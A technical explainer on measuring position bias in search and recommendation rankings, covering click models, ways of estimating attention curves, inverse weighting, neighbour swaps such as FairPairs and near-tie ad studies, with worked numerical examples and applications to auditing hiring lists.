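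Everyone sees rank 1. If the item there has quality 0.5, half of the viewers click and leave, so only half reach rank 2. If its quality is 0.1, nine in ten reach rank 2. An item of quality 0.4 at rank 2 would then have a click rate of 0.20 in the first list and 0.36 in the second, although neither the item nor its rank has changed. More generally, with q(k) for the quality of the item at rank k:

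A(k) = (1 − q(1)) × (1 − q(2)) × … × (1 − q(k − 1))

chance of a click at rank k = A(k) × q(k)

The table applies the model to the five sorted items from the first section, in their original order and in reverse.

| Rank | Best first: quality | Attention | Click | Worst first: quality | Attention | Click |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.20 | 1.000 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.25 | 0.800 | 0.200 |
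| 3 | 0.30 | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.30 | 0.600 | 0.180 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.210 | 0.053 | 0.40 | 0.420 | 0.168 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.158 | 0.032 | 0.50 | 0.252 | 0.126 |

The item of quality 0.30 stays at rank 3 in both lists, but gets twice as many clicks when the weaker items come first. An attention curve estimated from the first list would be wrong for the second. *Cascade Model-based Propensity Estimation for Counterfactual Learning to Rank* (2020) makes the more general point that attention estimates based on the position-based model are inaccurate when viewers follow the cascade model.

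In both lists the clicks add up to 0.874. The order affects whom the viewer chooses, but not whether they choose someone. In a hiring list that worked this way, every offer a candidate gained by being placed higher would be one that another candidate lost.

The eye-tracking study gives some reason to doubt the strict version of the model, which predicts the same number of clicks in any order. Students who saw Google's results in reverse order clicked less than those who saw the usual order. The groups were small, so the difference could be due to chance, but it fits the idea that some people give up after a few poor results. The students also seem to have skipped some results above the one they clicked.

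### A test on live search results

In *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models* (2008), Craswell, Zoeter and colleagues tested the cascade model against its rivals by reordering results for real users of a major search engine. Because they chose the changes, they could see how clicks on the same result varied with its position. They then compared how well each model explained the differences.

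One study compared four hypotheses about how position affects clicks. The first was that position has no effect and people consider every result on its merits. The second was that some people click on the top result whatever it is. The third was that attention declines with rank, and the fourth was that people follow a cascade, reading from the top down until they click. The researchers also fitted a log-odds model for comparison.

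The cascade model best explained clicks near the top of the list. Neither indiscriminate clicking on rank 1 nor a simple decline in attention explained the data well. But for lower results, the most accurate hypothesis was that position has no effect, according to *Papers from WSDM 2008 on click position bias and social bookmark data* (2007), a blog post about the study. Craswell and his co-authors suggested that people first take anything near the top that looks good enough and, if nothing does, look through the whole list before choosing.

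This agrees with the eye-tracking study, in which students who scrolled past the visible part of the page looked at the remaining results fairly evenly. In *Efficient Multiple-Click Models in Web Search*, Guo, Liu and Wang (2009) offer another explanation, that the cascade model did worse at the bottom mostly because it allows only one click per search. Both explanations could be true, since people who read to the bottom are also likely to click more than once.

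*An engine not a camera* (2024) found that rank still matters on Google. Swapping the first result with the second for some searches, and with the third for others, had a significant effect on clicks.

### What happens after a click

The dependent click model, which Guo and colleagues introduced, allows viewers to return to the list. A viewer who clicks at rank k continues to the next item with probability λ(k), and a viewer who doesn't click always continues. The attention probability at the next rank is therefore:

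A(k + 1) = A(k) × (1 − q(k) + λ(k) × q(k))

If the first item has quality 0.5 and 40% of those who click on it return to the list (λ = 0.4), then 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 70% of viewers reach the second item. This is the cascade model when λ is 0, and position bias disappears when λ is 1 because everyone sees every item. λ should be higher for recruiters, who contact many people for each job, than for someone looking for one website.

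Guo and colleagues tested the dependent click model on a sample of searches from July 2008, using about 4.8 million to fit it and another 4.0 million to test it. They compared it with a simpler model in which viewers look at every result. The two models predicted the first click about equally well. The dependent click model predicted the last click better, closing about 30% of the gap between the simpler model's error and the lowest error possible. Overall, it fitted the observed clicks about 7% better.

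The model matched the top five ranks closely but predicted too few clicks at the bottom. The last click fell on the tenth result more often than on the eighth or ninth, and Guo and colleagues suspect this is because people read differently once they have scrolled to the end. They left out searches without any click, so their data could not show how often people give up.

Dupret and Piwowarski's user browsing model, from 2008, allows people to give up. Attention depends on an item's rank and on how far it is below the last item the viewer clicked. For a viewer whose last click was d places above rank k:

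chance of a click at rank k, given the earlier clicks = G(k, d) × q(k)

In the user browsing model, G(k, d) is the probability that a viewer looks at the item at rank k when their last click was d ranks above it. Each rank also has a separate value for viewers who have not clicked yet. A viewer who has just clicked on the fourth item may be very likely to look at the fifth, while one who last clicked on the first item and then passed over three others may have lost interest. The dependent click model cannot represent this loss of interest, because in that model a viewer who passes over an item always looks at the next. The user browsing model requires more data, since for ten ranks it has 55 attention values to estimate, while the dependent click model has nine values of λ.

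### When a click disappoints

In the models so far, it makes no difference whether the clicked item turned out to be any good. Chapelle and Zhang's dynamic Bayesian network model separates the appeal of an item in the list from the satisfaction it gives afterwards. A viewer who looks at the item at rank k clicks on it with probability q(k). If the viewer clicks, the item satisfies them with probability s(k), and a satisfied viewer stops. Anyone else continues to the next item with probability g, which measures persistence, and otherwise gives up. This gives:

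A(k + 1) = A(k) × g × (1 − q(k) × s(k))

Suppose two items each attract a click from half of the people who see them, and g is 0.9. If the first satisfies 80% of those who click, then 0.9 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.8) = 54% of its viewers go on to the next item. If the second has a misleading title and satisfies only 10%, about 86% go on. More people therefore see an item when the one above it satisfies fewer viewers, even if the click rate is the same. When g and s both equal 1, the model is the same as the cascade model.

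Attention to an item in this model depends on both its rank and the items above it. Predictions on Chapelle and Zhang's data were most accurate with g set to 0.9. At that value, only 39% of viewers would look at rank 10, even if none of them found anything satisfying higher up.

They compared the models on 58 million searches from the British version of a commercial search engine. For each page that had appeared both at rank 1 and lower down, they removed the searches in which it came first, fitted each model to the rest, and predicted how often people would click on the page at rank 1. This is the same task as calculating a position-adjusted outcome, so the results are more useful for that purpose than a general measure of fit.

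The dynamic Bayesian network model had the smallest errors. The cascade model did better than the position-based model and about as well as the log-odds model, although the researchers could test it only on searches with exactly one click. Surprisingly, the models that used only rank became less accurate for pages with very many searches. Many of these were searches for a particular website, such as "myspace", where the top result makes the most difference. For www.myspace.com, the dynamic Bayesian network model predicted a click rate of 95% at rank 1, and the actual rate was 97%.

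More data therefore did not remove the error caused by ignoring the items above. The new model's assumption that people click from top to bottom was a much smaller problem. Only about 3% of searches had clicks in any other order, and Chapelle and Zhang excluded them.

They also found that many results got no clicks because users had clicked on something else on the page. When they added the advertisements and spelling suggestions above the results and the page links below them to the model, its estimates of quality agreed better with human editors' ratings. On a hiring or shopping site, featured items outside the ranked list could also draw clicks away from the items in it.

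### Good predictions with poor estimates of quality

The more complex models do not always do better. In Gollapudi and Panigrahy's test, the user browsing model had an average error of 43%, compared with 39% for the simpler position-based model, but it did better on a measure based on the probabilities the models gave to the observed clicks.

Srikant and colleagues, who worked at Google, identified a deeper problem with the models that use earlier clicks. These models attribute any change in later clicks to attention, but a click also reveals something about the viewer. Some people who search for "Canon S90" want to buy the camera now, and others only want to read about it. Those who click on the first advertisement are more likely to be buyers, so they are also more likely to click on the second if they see it. The second advertisement's quality for a given viewer therefore depends on what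 that viewer wants, and can differ from its average quality over all viewers.

To test this, they used searches in which the person had clicked on an advertisement below the one being studied. They could be fairly sure that the person had seen the one being studied, since people mostly read from top to bottom. If a click higher up affected only attention, it should have made no difference in these cases. But the click rate on the advertisement being studied was 2.7 times as high when the person had also clicked on something above it. This shows that the viewer's interest explains a large part of the pattern, though it does not rule out an effect on attention.

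They then built a model that used clicks both above and below an advertisement to infer whether the viewer had looked at it. On past data, it predicted clicks better than the user browsing model, which did better than the position-based model. A model that explained the same patterns entirely by the viewer's interest did better still.

The researchers next used the first of these models to rank advertisements for a small share of Google's live searches. It produced less revenue and a lower click rate than the position-based model. They had expected the opposite, and the result held when they adjusted other parts of the system. The live version only approximated the new model, by changing the two million quality estimates that mattered most, so the experiment is more reliable on which model did better than on the size of the gap.

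A model can predict clicks accurately and still misjudge item quality. In an extreme case, a model that sets attention to 1 whenever a person clicked and to 0 whenever they did not would reproduce every click while assigning every item a quality of 1. Accurate predictions show that the product of attention and quality is right, but an analyst needs separate estimates of the two to compare items.

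The same confusion could affect a hiring audit. A recruiter with an urgent vacancy may contact many of the candidates they see, while one with no real need may contact nobody. Contacts will therefore tend to follow other contacts, and a model that ignores this difference between recruiters will attribute the pattern to recruiters paying more attention after contacting someone. It will then predict more contacts for candidates listed just below popular ones, and will underrate those candidates when they receive only the usual number.

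## Estimating the attention curve from data

As the five-item example showed, we cannot use clicks to separate attention from quality if every item stays at its own rank. Statisticians call this a failure of identification. Showing an item at more than one rank solves the problem.

Suppose an item gets 1,800 clicks in 10,000 showings at rank 2 and 2,400 clicks in 10,000 showings at rank 1. Its quality is the same at both ranks, so it cancels when we divide one click rate by the other:

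A(2) / A(1) = (A(2) × q) / (A(1) × q) = 0.18 / 0.24 = 0.75

Viewers are three quarters as likely to look at rank 2 as at rank 1. With this many showings, the 95% confidence interval for that ratio is about 0.71 to 0.79.

Analysts can estimate only the ratios of attention between ranks from clicks, however many items change rank, so they set attention at rank 1 to 1. In the worked example, relative attention at ranks 1 to 5 is then 1, 0.75, 0.56, 0.50 and 0.45. These relative values are enough to compare items or groups, because changing the scale multiplies all their estimated qualities by the same factor.

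### Which ranks the data connect

Two ranks can be compared even if no item has appeared at both. If one item moves between ranks 1 and 2 and another between ranks 2 and 3, multiplying the two ratios compares rank 3 with rank 1. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) proved the general condition in *Identifiability Matters*. It uses a graph with a point for each rank and a line between two points if some item has appeared at both ranks. Clicks determine the relative quality of all the items if, and only if, every point can be reached from every other along the lines.

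Suppose items in the five-item list move within the top three ranks and within the bottom two, but never from one set to the other. The analyst can work out that rank 5 gets 90% as much attention as rank 4, but cannot compare the attention either rank gets with that of the top three. If group A's items are always in the top three and group B's are always in the bottom two, the analyst cannot tell from the clicks which group's items are better.

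Chen and colleagues suggest two repairs. One is to move an item across the gap. The number of showings this takes, for a given precision, is proportional to 1/p + 1/p′ − 2, where p and p′ are the item's click rates at the two ranks. This expression equals 10.5 for moving an item of quality 0.30 from rank 1 to rank 4, and 92.4 for moving an item of quality 0.05 from rank 3 to rank 4, so the weaker item needs about nine times as many showings. Popular items and ranks that viewers often look at therefore require fewer showings, but the formula leaves out the inconvenience to viewers of finding a popular item further down.

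The other way to close the gap is to assume that the two ranks bordering it get equal attention. This requires no new data but introduces an error. In the example, rank 4 has an attention probability of 0.40, but the assumption raises it to rank 3's value of 0.45, which makes every item at ranks 4 and 5 look 11% worse than it is.

Gaps become more likely when attention depends on more than rank. *Unidentified and Confounded?* gives the example of a page with five positions, three types of content and two types of device, which makes 30 combinations to connect. Chen and colleagues also found disconnected data in TianGong-ST, a set of real search logs.

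### Shuffling the list

The most direct way to compare attention across ranks is to show some viewers the top results in random order. Each item is then equally likely to appear at any of these ranks, so average quality is the same at all of them. Under the position-based model, click rates are therefore proportional to attention, and the analyst only has to count clicks by rank.

Wang, Golbandi and colleagues (2018), in *Position Bias Estimation for Unbiased Learning to Rank in Personal Search*, measured how much shuffling results hurt users of an email search and a file search. They scored each search as 1 divided by the rank of the clicked result, so a click on the fourth result scored 0.25. Shuffling the top three emails lowered the average score by 14%, and shuffling the top five files lowered it by 31%. The score leaves out people who gave up without clicking. Swapping only neighbouring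 results lowered the score by at most half as much and produced almost the same attention curves, which is some evidence that the position-based model fits these two services.

### Swapping selected ranks

A platform can also swap just two results and leave the rest of the list alone. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) describes an experiment of this kind on a live search engine for scientific articles. For seven days, the search engine swapped the top result with the result at a randomly chosen rank from 1 to 21, where choosing 1 left the list unchanged. Because chance decided where the original top result appeared, its click rate at each rank divided by its click rate at rank 1 estimates how much attention that rank gets relative to rank 1.

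The lowest relative attention they found was about 0.12. But they had smoothed the noisy ratios by averaging them with the raw click rates at each rank. Raw click rates usually fall too steeply, so the smoothing may have brought back some of the error the experiment was meant to remove.

Swaps disturb the list less than a full shuffle, and the platform needs them for only a small share of searches. But each swap probably moves the best result down and puts a weaker one in its place. This is bad for the viewer and can distort the estimate if attention depends on the items above. In the cascade example of the previous section, 15.8% of viewers reach rank 5 when the best items come first. Swapping the items at ranks 1 and 5 puts the weakest item at the top, so fewer viewers stop there and 25.2% reach rank 5. The experiment would overstate normal attention at rank 5 by 60%.

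### Rank changes that happen anyway

Many platforms test several rankers at once, so they already show the same item at different ranks. *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* explains how to use these tests. For each search, the analyst works out where every ranker would have placed each item. If the platform assigns searches to rankers at random, and one ranker puts an item at rank 1 while another puts it at rank 2, chance decides which rank the item gets. The analyst pools many different searches in which the rankers disagree about the same two ranks, so the same search never has to occur twice.

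When pooling clicks from different rankers, the analyst has to account for how often the platform uses each one. Suppose ranker A handles 90% of searches and puts an item of quality 0.40 first and an item of quality 0.20 second, while ranker B handles the rest and reverses them. Attention is 0.80 at rank 1 and 0.60 at rank 2. The overall click rates are 0.304 at rank 1 and 0.132 at rank 2, a ratio of only 0.43, because the better item is usually first. If the analyst instead calculates each item's click rate at each rank and gives the two items equal weight, the averages are 0.24 and 0.18, and the ratio is the correct 0.75.

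This method needs no experiments on viewers beyond the tests the platform was already running, but it requires all the rankers to receive the same mix of viewers and searches. Random assignment ensures this, but comparing last year's ranker with this year's does not, because the people searching and what they want may have changed.

The researchers tried the method on arXiv's full-text search from May to August 2018. They used about half of roughly 53,000 searches to compare three rankers and the other half for a swap experiment. The attention curves from the two halves had a similar shape, and the one from the rankers had a much narrower confidence interval. Only 7% of papers had the same rank under all three rankers, so nearly every paper provided useful data. In Google Drive's file search, by contrast, two rankers gave the same top five results for 75% of searches, but with about 878,000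 searches the estimate was still close to the one from a separate swap experiment.

In both tests, the researchers fitted all pairs of ranks together. In simulations, multiplying the ratios of neighbouring ranks instead required at least ten times as much data for the same accuracy. The approach can also produce different curves for different kinds of search without further experiments. *Intervention Harvesting for Context-Dependent Examination-Bias Estimation* (2018) extends it to attention that depends on context as well as rank.

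### Estimating attention and quality together

If a platform has no experiments to draw on, analysts can try to estimate attention and quality together from ordinary clicks. A common procedure is expectation-maximisation, which starts with guesses and improves them step by step. A click means that the viewer looked at the item and found it suitable. For a showing without a click, the current guesses give two probabilities:

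chance that the viewer looked, given no click = A(k) × (1 − q) / (1 − A(k) × q)

chance that the item was suitable, given no click = q × (1 − A(k)) / (1 − A(k) × q)

For the item with 1,800 clicks in 10,000 showings at rank 2, the analyst might start with guesses of 0.80 for attention and 0.30 for quality. For each of the 8,200 showings without a click, the chance that the viewer looked is then 0.737. The new estimate of attention is (1,800 + 8,200 × 0.737) / 10,000 = 0.784. The same calculation for quality gives 0.245. The predicted click rate falls from 0.24 to 0.192, closer to the observed 0.18. In practice, the attention estimate for a rank averages over all the items shown there, and the quality estimate for an item averages over all the ranks where it has appeared. The analyst repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

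This procedure cannot separate attention from quality when an item's rank never changes. If the item has only ever appeared at rank 2, the estimates will converge to some pair of numbers whose product is 0.18, and the starting guesses determine which pair.

In email search, each message belongs to one person and may receive only a few clicks. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a model to predict quality from the features that the search engine already used for ranking, rather than estimating each message's quality separately. This let them compare similar messages at different ranks instead of needing the same message to appear at several ranks. The method does not worsen viewers' search results, but it depends on the model predicting quality well.

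In email search, a ranker trained with this curve scored 1.95% higher than one trained without any correction, close to the 2.14% gain from the curve based on random swaps. In file search, neither curve made much difference. *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* tested the same procedure on Google Drive and found that its curve differed considerably from the one from the swap experiment, though less than the raw click rates did. For eBay search, *Position Bias Estimation for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank in eCommerce Search* (Aslanyan and Porwal, 2018) reports that a ranker trained with its own estimates of attention did better than one trained with estimates from expectation-maximisation. An attention curve may thus improve a ranker without being accurate enough for an audit.

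*Unbiased Learning to Rank with Unbiased Propensity Estimation* (2018) presents another method that trains a ranker and an attention model together. The method uses the current attention estimates to correct the clicks that train the ranker, and the current quality estimates to correct the clicks that train the attention model.

### Two-part neural networks

The two-tower model also learns quality and attention together, using a separate neural network for each. The sum of the two networks' scores is the predicted log-odds of a click. After training, the platform ranks new items using only the quality network. Companies such as Airbnb and Yandex have used this model for search.

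*Unidentified and Confounded?* works out what data this model requires. If each item has its own quality score, items have to change rank, as with the other methods. If the model predicts quality from features, it is enough for items with similar features to appear at different ranks, provided that small differences in features never cause large jumps in predicted quality.

The researchers confirmed this in simulations with a million search sessions, using features of real Bing search results. With a separate score for each item and a fixed order, the model failed to recover the true attention curve. Showing some viewers a random order fixed the problem. When the model instead predicted quality from features, it recovered the curve even though no item changed rank. Conditions were ideal because the model had every feature that affected quality and the right kind of formula for combining them.

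With real data sets, adding features helps the model predict clicks but makes it harder to find similar items at different ranks. Using fewer features or a simpler network reduces this problem, but increases the risk of leaving out something that matters.

### How the old ranker can distort the estimates

A good ranker does not in itself bias the two-tower model. *Unidentified and Confounded?* proves that, given enough data, the old ranker's ordering has no effect on the estimates if the model can reproduce the true click probabilities and the data connect the ranks. Bias arises when the model's errors are related to rank, for example because the old ranker used information that the model lacks.

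Suppose a hiring platform's ranker uses recruiters' private notes, which the analyst never sees. Two candidates have identical CVs, but the notes favour one. That candidate has a quality of 0.40 and always appears at rank 1, while the other has a quality of 0.20 and always appears at rank 2. Attention is 0.80 at rank 1 and 0.60 at rank 2, so their click rates are 0.32 and 0.12. A model that estimates quality from the CVs alone has to give both candidates the same quality. It therefore attributes the whole difference in clicks to attention and estimates the ratio of attention at rank 2 to attention at rank 1 as 0.375 instead of 0.75. Correcting the click rates with this ratio would make the two candidates look equally good.

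The simulations produced the same kind of error. When the ranker used 136 features and the model had only 100 of them, the estimated curve was wrong, and the error grew as the list was randomized less often. Using too simple a formula for quality had a similar effect. The distortion was just as strong when the ranker put the best items at the bottom, because it depends on the ranker consistently putting certain items at certain ranks, whether or not the ranking is good.

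Wang and colleagues had seen a related problem when they added rank to the features in a model that predicts clicks. Because rank and the other features were closely related, the model could attribute clicks to either. When they removed rank to estimate quality, the model ordered results worse than one trained without it, by 4.4% in email search and 3.1% in file search.

*Unidentified and Confounded?* suggests weighting each showing by 1 divided by how often that item appears at that rank, so that rare placements count as much as common ones. In the simulations, this removed the ranker's influence as long as some of the lists were in random order. It could not help with a fixed order, because an item that never appears at a rank has no showings there to weight. Some error remained even when every list was random, because the model itself was wrong. The paper advises platforms to collect some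 randomised data and to check whether the model's prediction errors are related to where the ranker places items.

### From the curve to adjusted outcomes

Once analysts have a relative attention curve, they can divide each click by the relative attention at its rank to get the position-adjusted outcome. Researchers call this inverse weighting. At rank 5 of the worked example, relative attention is 0.45, so each click counts as 1 / 0.45 = 2.22 clicks.

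Under the position-based model, the adjustment is correct on average at every rank:

expected adjusted outcome = (A(k) × q) × (A(1) / A(k)) = A(1) × q

Joachims and colleagues proved that inverse weighting gives unbiased estimates of a ranker's performance, provided every relevant item has some chance of being seen. The analyst does not need to know whether viewers saw the items they did not click. The method also works when each search occurs only once, because the weight depends on an item's rank and not on the item itself.

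The adjusted outcomes become noisy where attention is low. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 showings of an item whose click rate at rank 1 would be 0.24.

| Relative attention | Expected clicks | Weight of each click | Standard error of the adjusted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 240 | 1 | 0.014 |
| 0.45 | 108 | 2.2 | 0.022 |
| 0.12 | 29 | 8.3 | 0.044 |
| 0.01 | 2.4 | 100 | 0.155 |

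At a relative attention of 0.01, a single extra click raises the adjusted outcome by 0.1. The figures also depend on the analyst knowing the curve exactly. If relative attention is 0.12 but the analyst estimates it as 0.06, the adjusted outcome will be twice as high as it should be, no matter how many showings there are.

Joachims and colleagues studied the trade-off in simulations where attention was inversely proportional to rank. With plenty of clicks, a ranker trained on weighted clicks came close to one trained on complete expert ratings, while a ranker trained on raw clicks hardly improved as the data grew. With few clicks, the ranker trained on raw clicks did better because the weighted data were noisier. Overestimating low attention probabilities did less harm than underestimating them.

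Capping the weights is a common way to reduce the noise. If no click can count as more than ten clicks, the standard error in the last row of the table falls to about 0.015, but the expected adjusted outcome falls from 0.24 to 0.024. Li and colleagues show that capping can only lower the expected estimate. This may be acceptable when training a ranker, but in a comparison of groups it disadvantages whichever group is more often at the bottom. An auditor could instead leave out the ranks where attention is very low and say that the result applies only to the rest of the list.

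Wood and Sidana (2022), in *Inverse Propensity Score based offline estimator for deterministic ranking lists*, compared predicted click rates with real ones at Just Eat Takeaway, a food delivery company. To predict a new ranker's click rate, they took clicks on restaurants under the existing ranker and multiplied each by the ratio of attention at the restaurant's new rank to attention at its old rank. In two 11-day live tests, the predictions rose and fell with the actual daily click rates but differed from them by a roughly constant amount. The researchers could not explain this gap, but they suggest that their attention estimates, which came from expectation-maximisation, may not have converged properly. Even a constant error could matter to an auditor if it affected one group more than another.

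### Baidu's search data

The largest public test of these methods uses 1.2 billion search sessions that the Chinese search engine Baidu recorded in April 2022. Experts also rated the results of about 7,000 queries. The paper that introduced the data tested several corrections for position bias and found no overall improvement. For one correction, inverse weighting, it used an attention curve built into a software library instead of estimating one from Baidu's clicks.

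*Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, Deffayet and colleagues, 2024) repeated the work more carefully, estimating the curve in four ways from about 1.8 million sessions. Three methods used pages that had appeared at different ranks for the same query, and one used expectation-maximisation with similar pages. All four gave much the same curve, with attention concentrated near the top.

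Correcting for position consistently improved click predictions, but it did not consistently improve rankings as judged by the experts. With small ranking models, the corrections made little or no difference. The researchers also trained six language models from scratch to rank results, and the models' scores are below. A higher score means that the results near the top had better expert ratings, and a random order scores about 6.7.

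| Trained on | No correction | Inverse weighting | Attention learned jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| One result at a time | 7.25 | 6.30 | 7.46 |
| Whole lists | 8.48 | 7.45 | 7.80 |

The best model used no correction, and training on whole lists helped more than any correction did. Inverse weighting lowered the score in both rows, and in one of them the score fell below that of a random order.

This does not show that the attention curve was wrong. Rankings from BM25, a decades-old formula that scores pages by matching words, fit the experts' ratings better than those from any of the models trained on clicks. Experts and users may value different things, and someone studying clicks or job offers is interested in what the viewers chose. The experts also rated results ranked far below the ten per page that users saw, so the models were scoring kinds of pages that were rare in their training data.

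Hager and colleagues think it unlikely that the data failed to connect the ranks, since different methods produced similar curves. This agreement is weaker evidence that the curve is accurate, because all the methods could share the same error. The researchers think pages probably changed rank because Baidu used information missing from the data, rather than by chance. If Baidu ranks a page higher for people who are more likely to want it, the page will get more clicks there even if attention is the same at every rank. All four methods would attribute those extra clicks to attention.

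## Comparing only items at nearby positions

Errors in an attention curve matter most when an analyst compares items from distant ranks, because the correction is then large. A common remedy is to compare each item only with its neighbours in the list. If viewers look at two neighbouring ranks almost equally often, most of the difference in outcomes should come from the items.

### How much attention changes between neighbours

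In the worked example, attention at ranks 1 to 5 is 0.80, 0.60, 0.45, 0.40 and 0.36. Rank 5 gets 90% as much attention as rank 4, so comparing the items at those two ranks works fairly well. But rank 2 gets only 75% as much as rank 1, so the second item has to be a third better than the first to get the same outcomes.

Under the position-based model, the gap between two neighbours is the sum of two parts:

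upper outcome − lower outcome = (mean attention × quality difference) + (attention difference × mean quality)

The table splits the gaps in the sorted list from the first section, where quality falls from 0.50 at the top to 0.20 at the bottom.

| Ranks compared | Outcome gap | Part from quality | Part from attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.160 | 0.070 | 0.090 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.105 | 0.0525 | 0.0525 |
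| 3 and 4 | 0.035 | 0.021 | 0.014 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.028 | 0.019 | 0.009 |

Quality accounts for about two thirds of the gap at the bottom of the list but less than half at the top.

Some analysts go further and compare only items that the ranker scores almost equally. This shrinks the part of the gap that comes from quality and barely changes the part that comes from attention. If the items at ranks 3 and 4 have qualities of 0.33 and 0.30, quality contributes 0.01275 to the gap and attention contributes 0.01575. If the two items are exactly equal in quality, the whole gap comes from attention.

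### Averaging over both orders

Item A has quality 0.33 and item B has quality 0.30. If each spends equal time in the top position, the effect of attention cancels out when they are compared.

| Order | A's outcome | B's outcome | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at rank 3, B at rank 4 | 0.45 × 0.33 = 0.1485 | 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.120 | +0.0285 |
| B at rank 3, A at rank 4 | 0.40 × 0.33 = 0.132 | 0.45 × 0.30 = 0.135 | −0.003 |

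In the second order, the better item has the worse outcome. The average over the two orders is:

(0.0285 − 0.003) / 2 = 0.01275 = 0.425 × 0.03

This is the mean attention at the two ranks times the true difference in quality. Half the difference between the two rows, 0.01575, is the part that comes from attention.

The average shows which item is better even if the analyst doesn't know the attention curve. Its size is harder to interpret, because the same difference in quality gives an average of 0.021 at ranks 1 and 2 but only 0.011 at ranks 4 and 5. Averaging also handles trust bias, which reweighting clicks by rank cannot remove in general. In the trust model, an unsuitable item gets some clicks because of its place in the list, and these clicks cancel because they are the same for both items.

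The two orders must count equally. If A is on top in 80% of showings and the analyst pools all the showings, the result is 0.0222 instead of 0.01275. The viewers who see each order must also be alike. Suppose A and B are equally good, but the ranker puts A on top for keen viewers, for whom both items have a quality of 0.40, and B on top for casual viewers, for whom both have a quality of 0.20. A's advantage in the first order is 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02, and B's in the second is 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01. A then comes out ahead by 0.005 on average, although neither group prefers it. Choosing the order at random prevents this bias.

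### Swapping neighbours at random

In *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs*, Radlinski and Joachims (2006) introduced FairPairs, a procedure that randomises the order of neighbouring results throughout a list. For each search, the search engine randomly pairs the results either as 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, or as 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on. It then swaps the two results in each pair with a probability of one half. No result moves more than one place, so viewers see nearly the usual list.

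When a viewer clicks the lower result of a pair, FairPairs records a vote for that result over the one above it. The analyst compares how often each result gets a vote when it is the lower one. In the example, A gets a click in 13.2% of its showings at rank 4 and B in 12.0%. Both figures come from the same rank, so the difference reflects the items. Clicks on the upper result would give a similar comparison, but Radlinski and Joachims preferred clicks on the lower one. People who click a result are more likely to have looked at the result just above it than at the one just below.

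Joachims proposed an earlier method in 2002 that also compared results within a list but did not randomise their order. It treated a click as a preference for the clicked result over the skipped results above it. Such preferences always contradict the order on the page, so a ranker could satisfy all of them by reversing the list.

FairPairs relies on two assumptions about viewers. The first is that clicks depend only on how relevant the results are, not on which documents they are. This fails if people skip a relevant paper because they have already read it. Swapping a pair changes both the lower result and the one just above it, and the second assumption is that the change in the lower result affects its clicks more than the change in the result above does.

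Radlinski and Joachims proved that the more relevant of two results is the one that gets more clicks when it is the lower of the pair, provided that both assumptions hold and the rest of the list does not depend on the pair's order. The proof does not establish how much more relevant that result is. Relevance also has to agree with what viewers see before they click, because a poor document with an appealing summary can still attract clicks.

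The researchers tested the procedure for about three months on a search engine for roughly 350,000 arXiv papers. Users, who did not know about the experiment, made 44,399 queries from 13,304 internet addresses and clicked 48,976 times. No experts had rated the results, so the researchers needed pairs where they could be fairly sure which result was better. They assumed that the fiftieth result was usually less relevant than the first few, and randomly swapped it with one of the top eight.

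Position strongly affected clicks. Users clicked the fifth result in only about 5% of queries, but they clicked the fiftieth more often than that when it appeared first or second. FairPairs still identified the fiftieth result as weaker, because it got fewer clicks when shown below a top result than the top result got when shown below it. This difference was statistically significant at each of the first five pairs of ranks. FairPairs could also detect smaller differences, such as those among the search engine's top three results. The result that the engine normally ranked higher won more votes than its neighbour, but the difference was significant only when the researchers combined two pairs of ranks.

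The experiment also tested the assumption about neighbours. A lower result got slightly more clicks when the result above it was relevant than when the fiftieth result was placed there. The researchers think people are more likely to give up after seeing a very poor result. The neighbour's effect on clicks was much smaller than that of the lower result's own relevance, as FairPairs requires, and it faded further down the list.

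### Near ties between advertisements

If a platform does not randomise the order of items, near ties in their scores may partly substitute for randomisation. When two items have almost the same score, a small change in either can reverse their order. Narayanan and Kalyanam (2015), in *Position Effects in Search Advertising and their Moderators*, used such near ties to measure the effect of position on advertisements in Google's search results.

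Google ordered advertisements by multiplying each advertiser's bid by a quality score, which depended mainly on how many clicks it expected. The researchers compared occasions when an advertiser only just beat the rival next to it with occasions when it only just lost. This is a regression-discontinuity design. It looks for a jump in outcomes at the point where the difference between the two scores crosses zero:

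effect of the higher position = average outcome just after crossing zero − average outcome just before

The method needs the scores of both rivals, which normally only Google can see. *Method and System for Measuring the Effectiveness of Search Advertising* (Kalyanam and Narayanan, 2013), a patent application for the technique, uses data from four competing retailers. The data were available because one retailer had bought the other three but let them advertise independently for a time. Of 23.7 million daily records covering nine months, only 330,336 showed two of the retailers in neighbouring positions with the scores needed. The main analysis kept the cases where the scores differed by less than 5% of a standard deviation.

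The comparison works only if advertisers cannot choose which side of a near tie they land on. They could not see their rivals' scores, so they could not aim to win narrowly. They also had little reason to try, since the winner paid only about as much as it needed to beat the next advertiser. The researchers also compared each advertiser with itself, for the same keyword, the same day of the week and the same setting for how closely a search had to match the keyword. This kept a strong brand that usually came first from creating a false effect of position.

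Comparing average outcomes between positions suggested very large effects, but comparing near ties showed much smaller ones, and only at some positions. Zimmerman (2015), in *Sridhar Narayanan*, an article from Stanford's business school, reports the gains in clicks. The last column of the table converts each gain into the ratio of clicks at the lower position to clicks at the higher one.

| Move | Gain in clicks | Lower position relative to higher |
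|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | about 20% | 0.83 |
| 3 to 2 | none | 1.00 |
| 4 to 3 | 10.7% | 0.90 |
| 6 to 5 | 16.7% | 0.86 |
| 7 to 6 | 19.5% | 0.84 |
| 8 to 7 | none | 1.00 |

"None" means any gain was too small to detect. In the patent application, the estimated gain for moving from third to second was 6%, which could easily have been chance.

The other near-tie estimates in the patent application are also close to the later ones, but there the simple comparisons underestimated the effect of position rather than overestimating it. The direction of the error may therefore depend on how an analyst makes the simple comparison.

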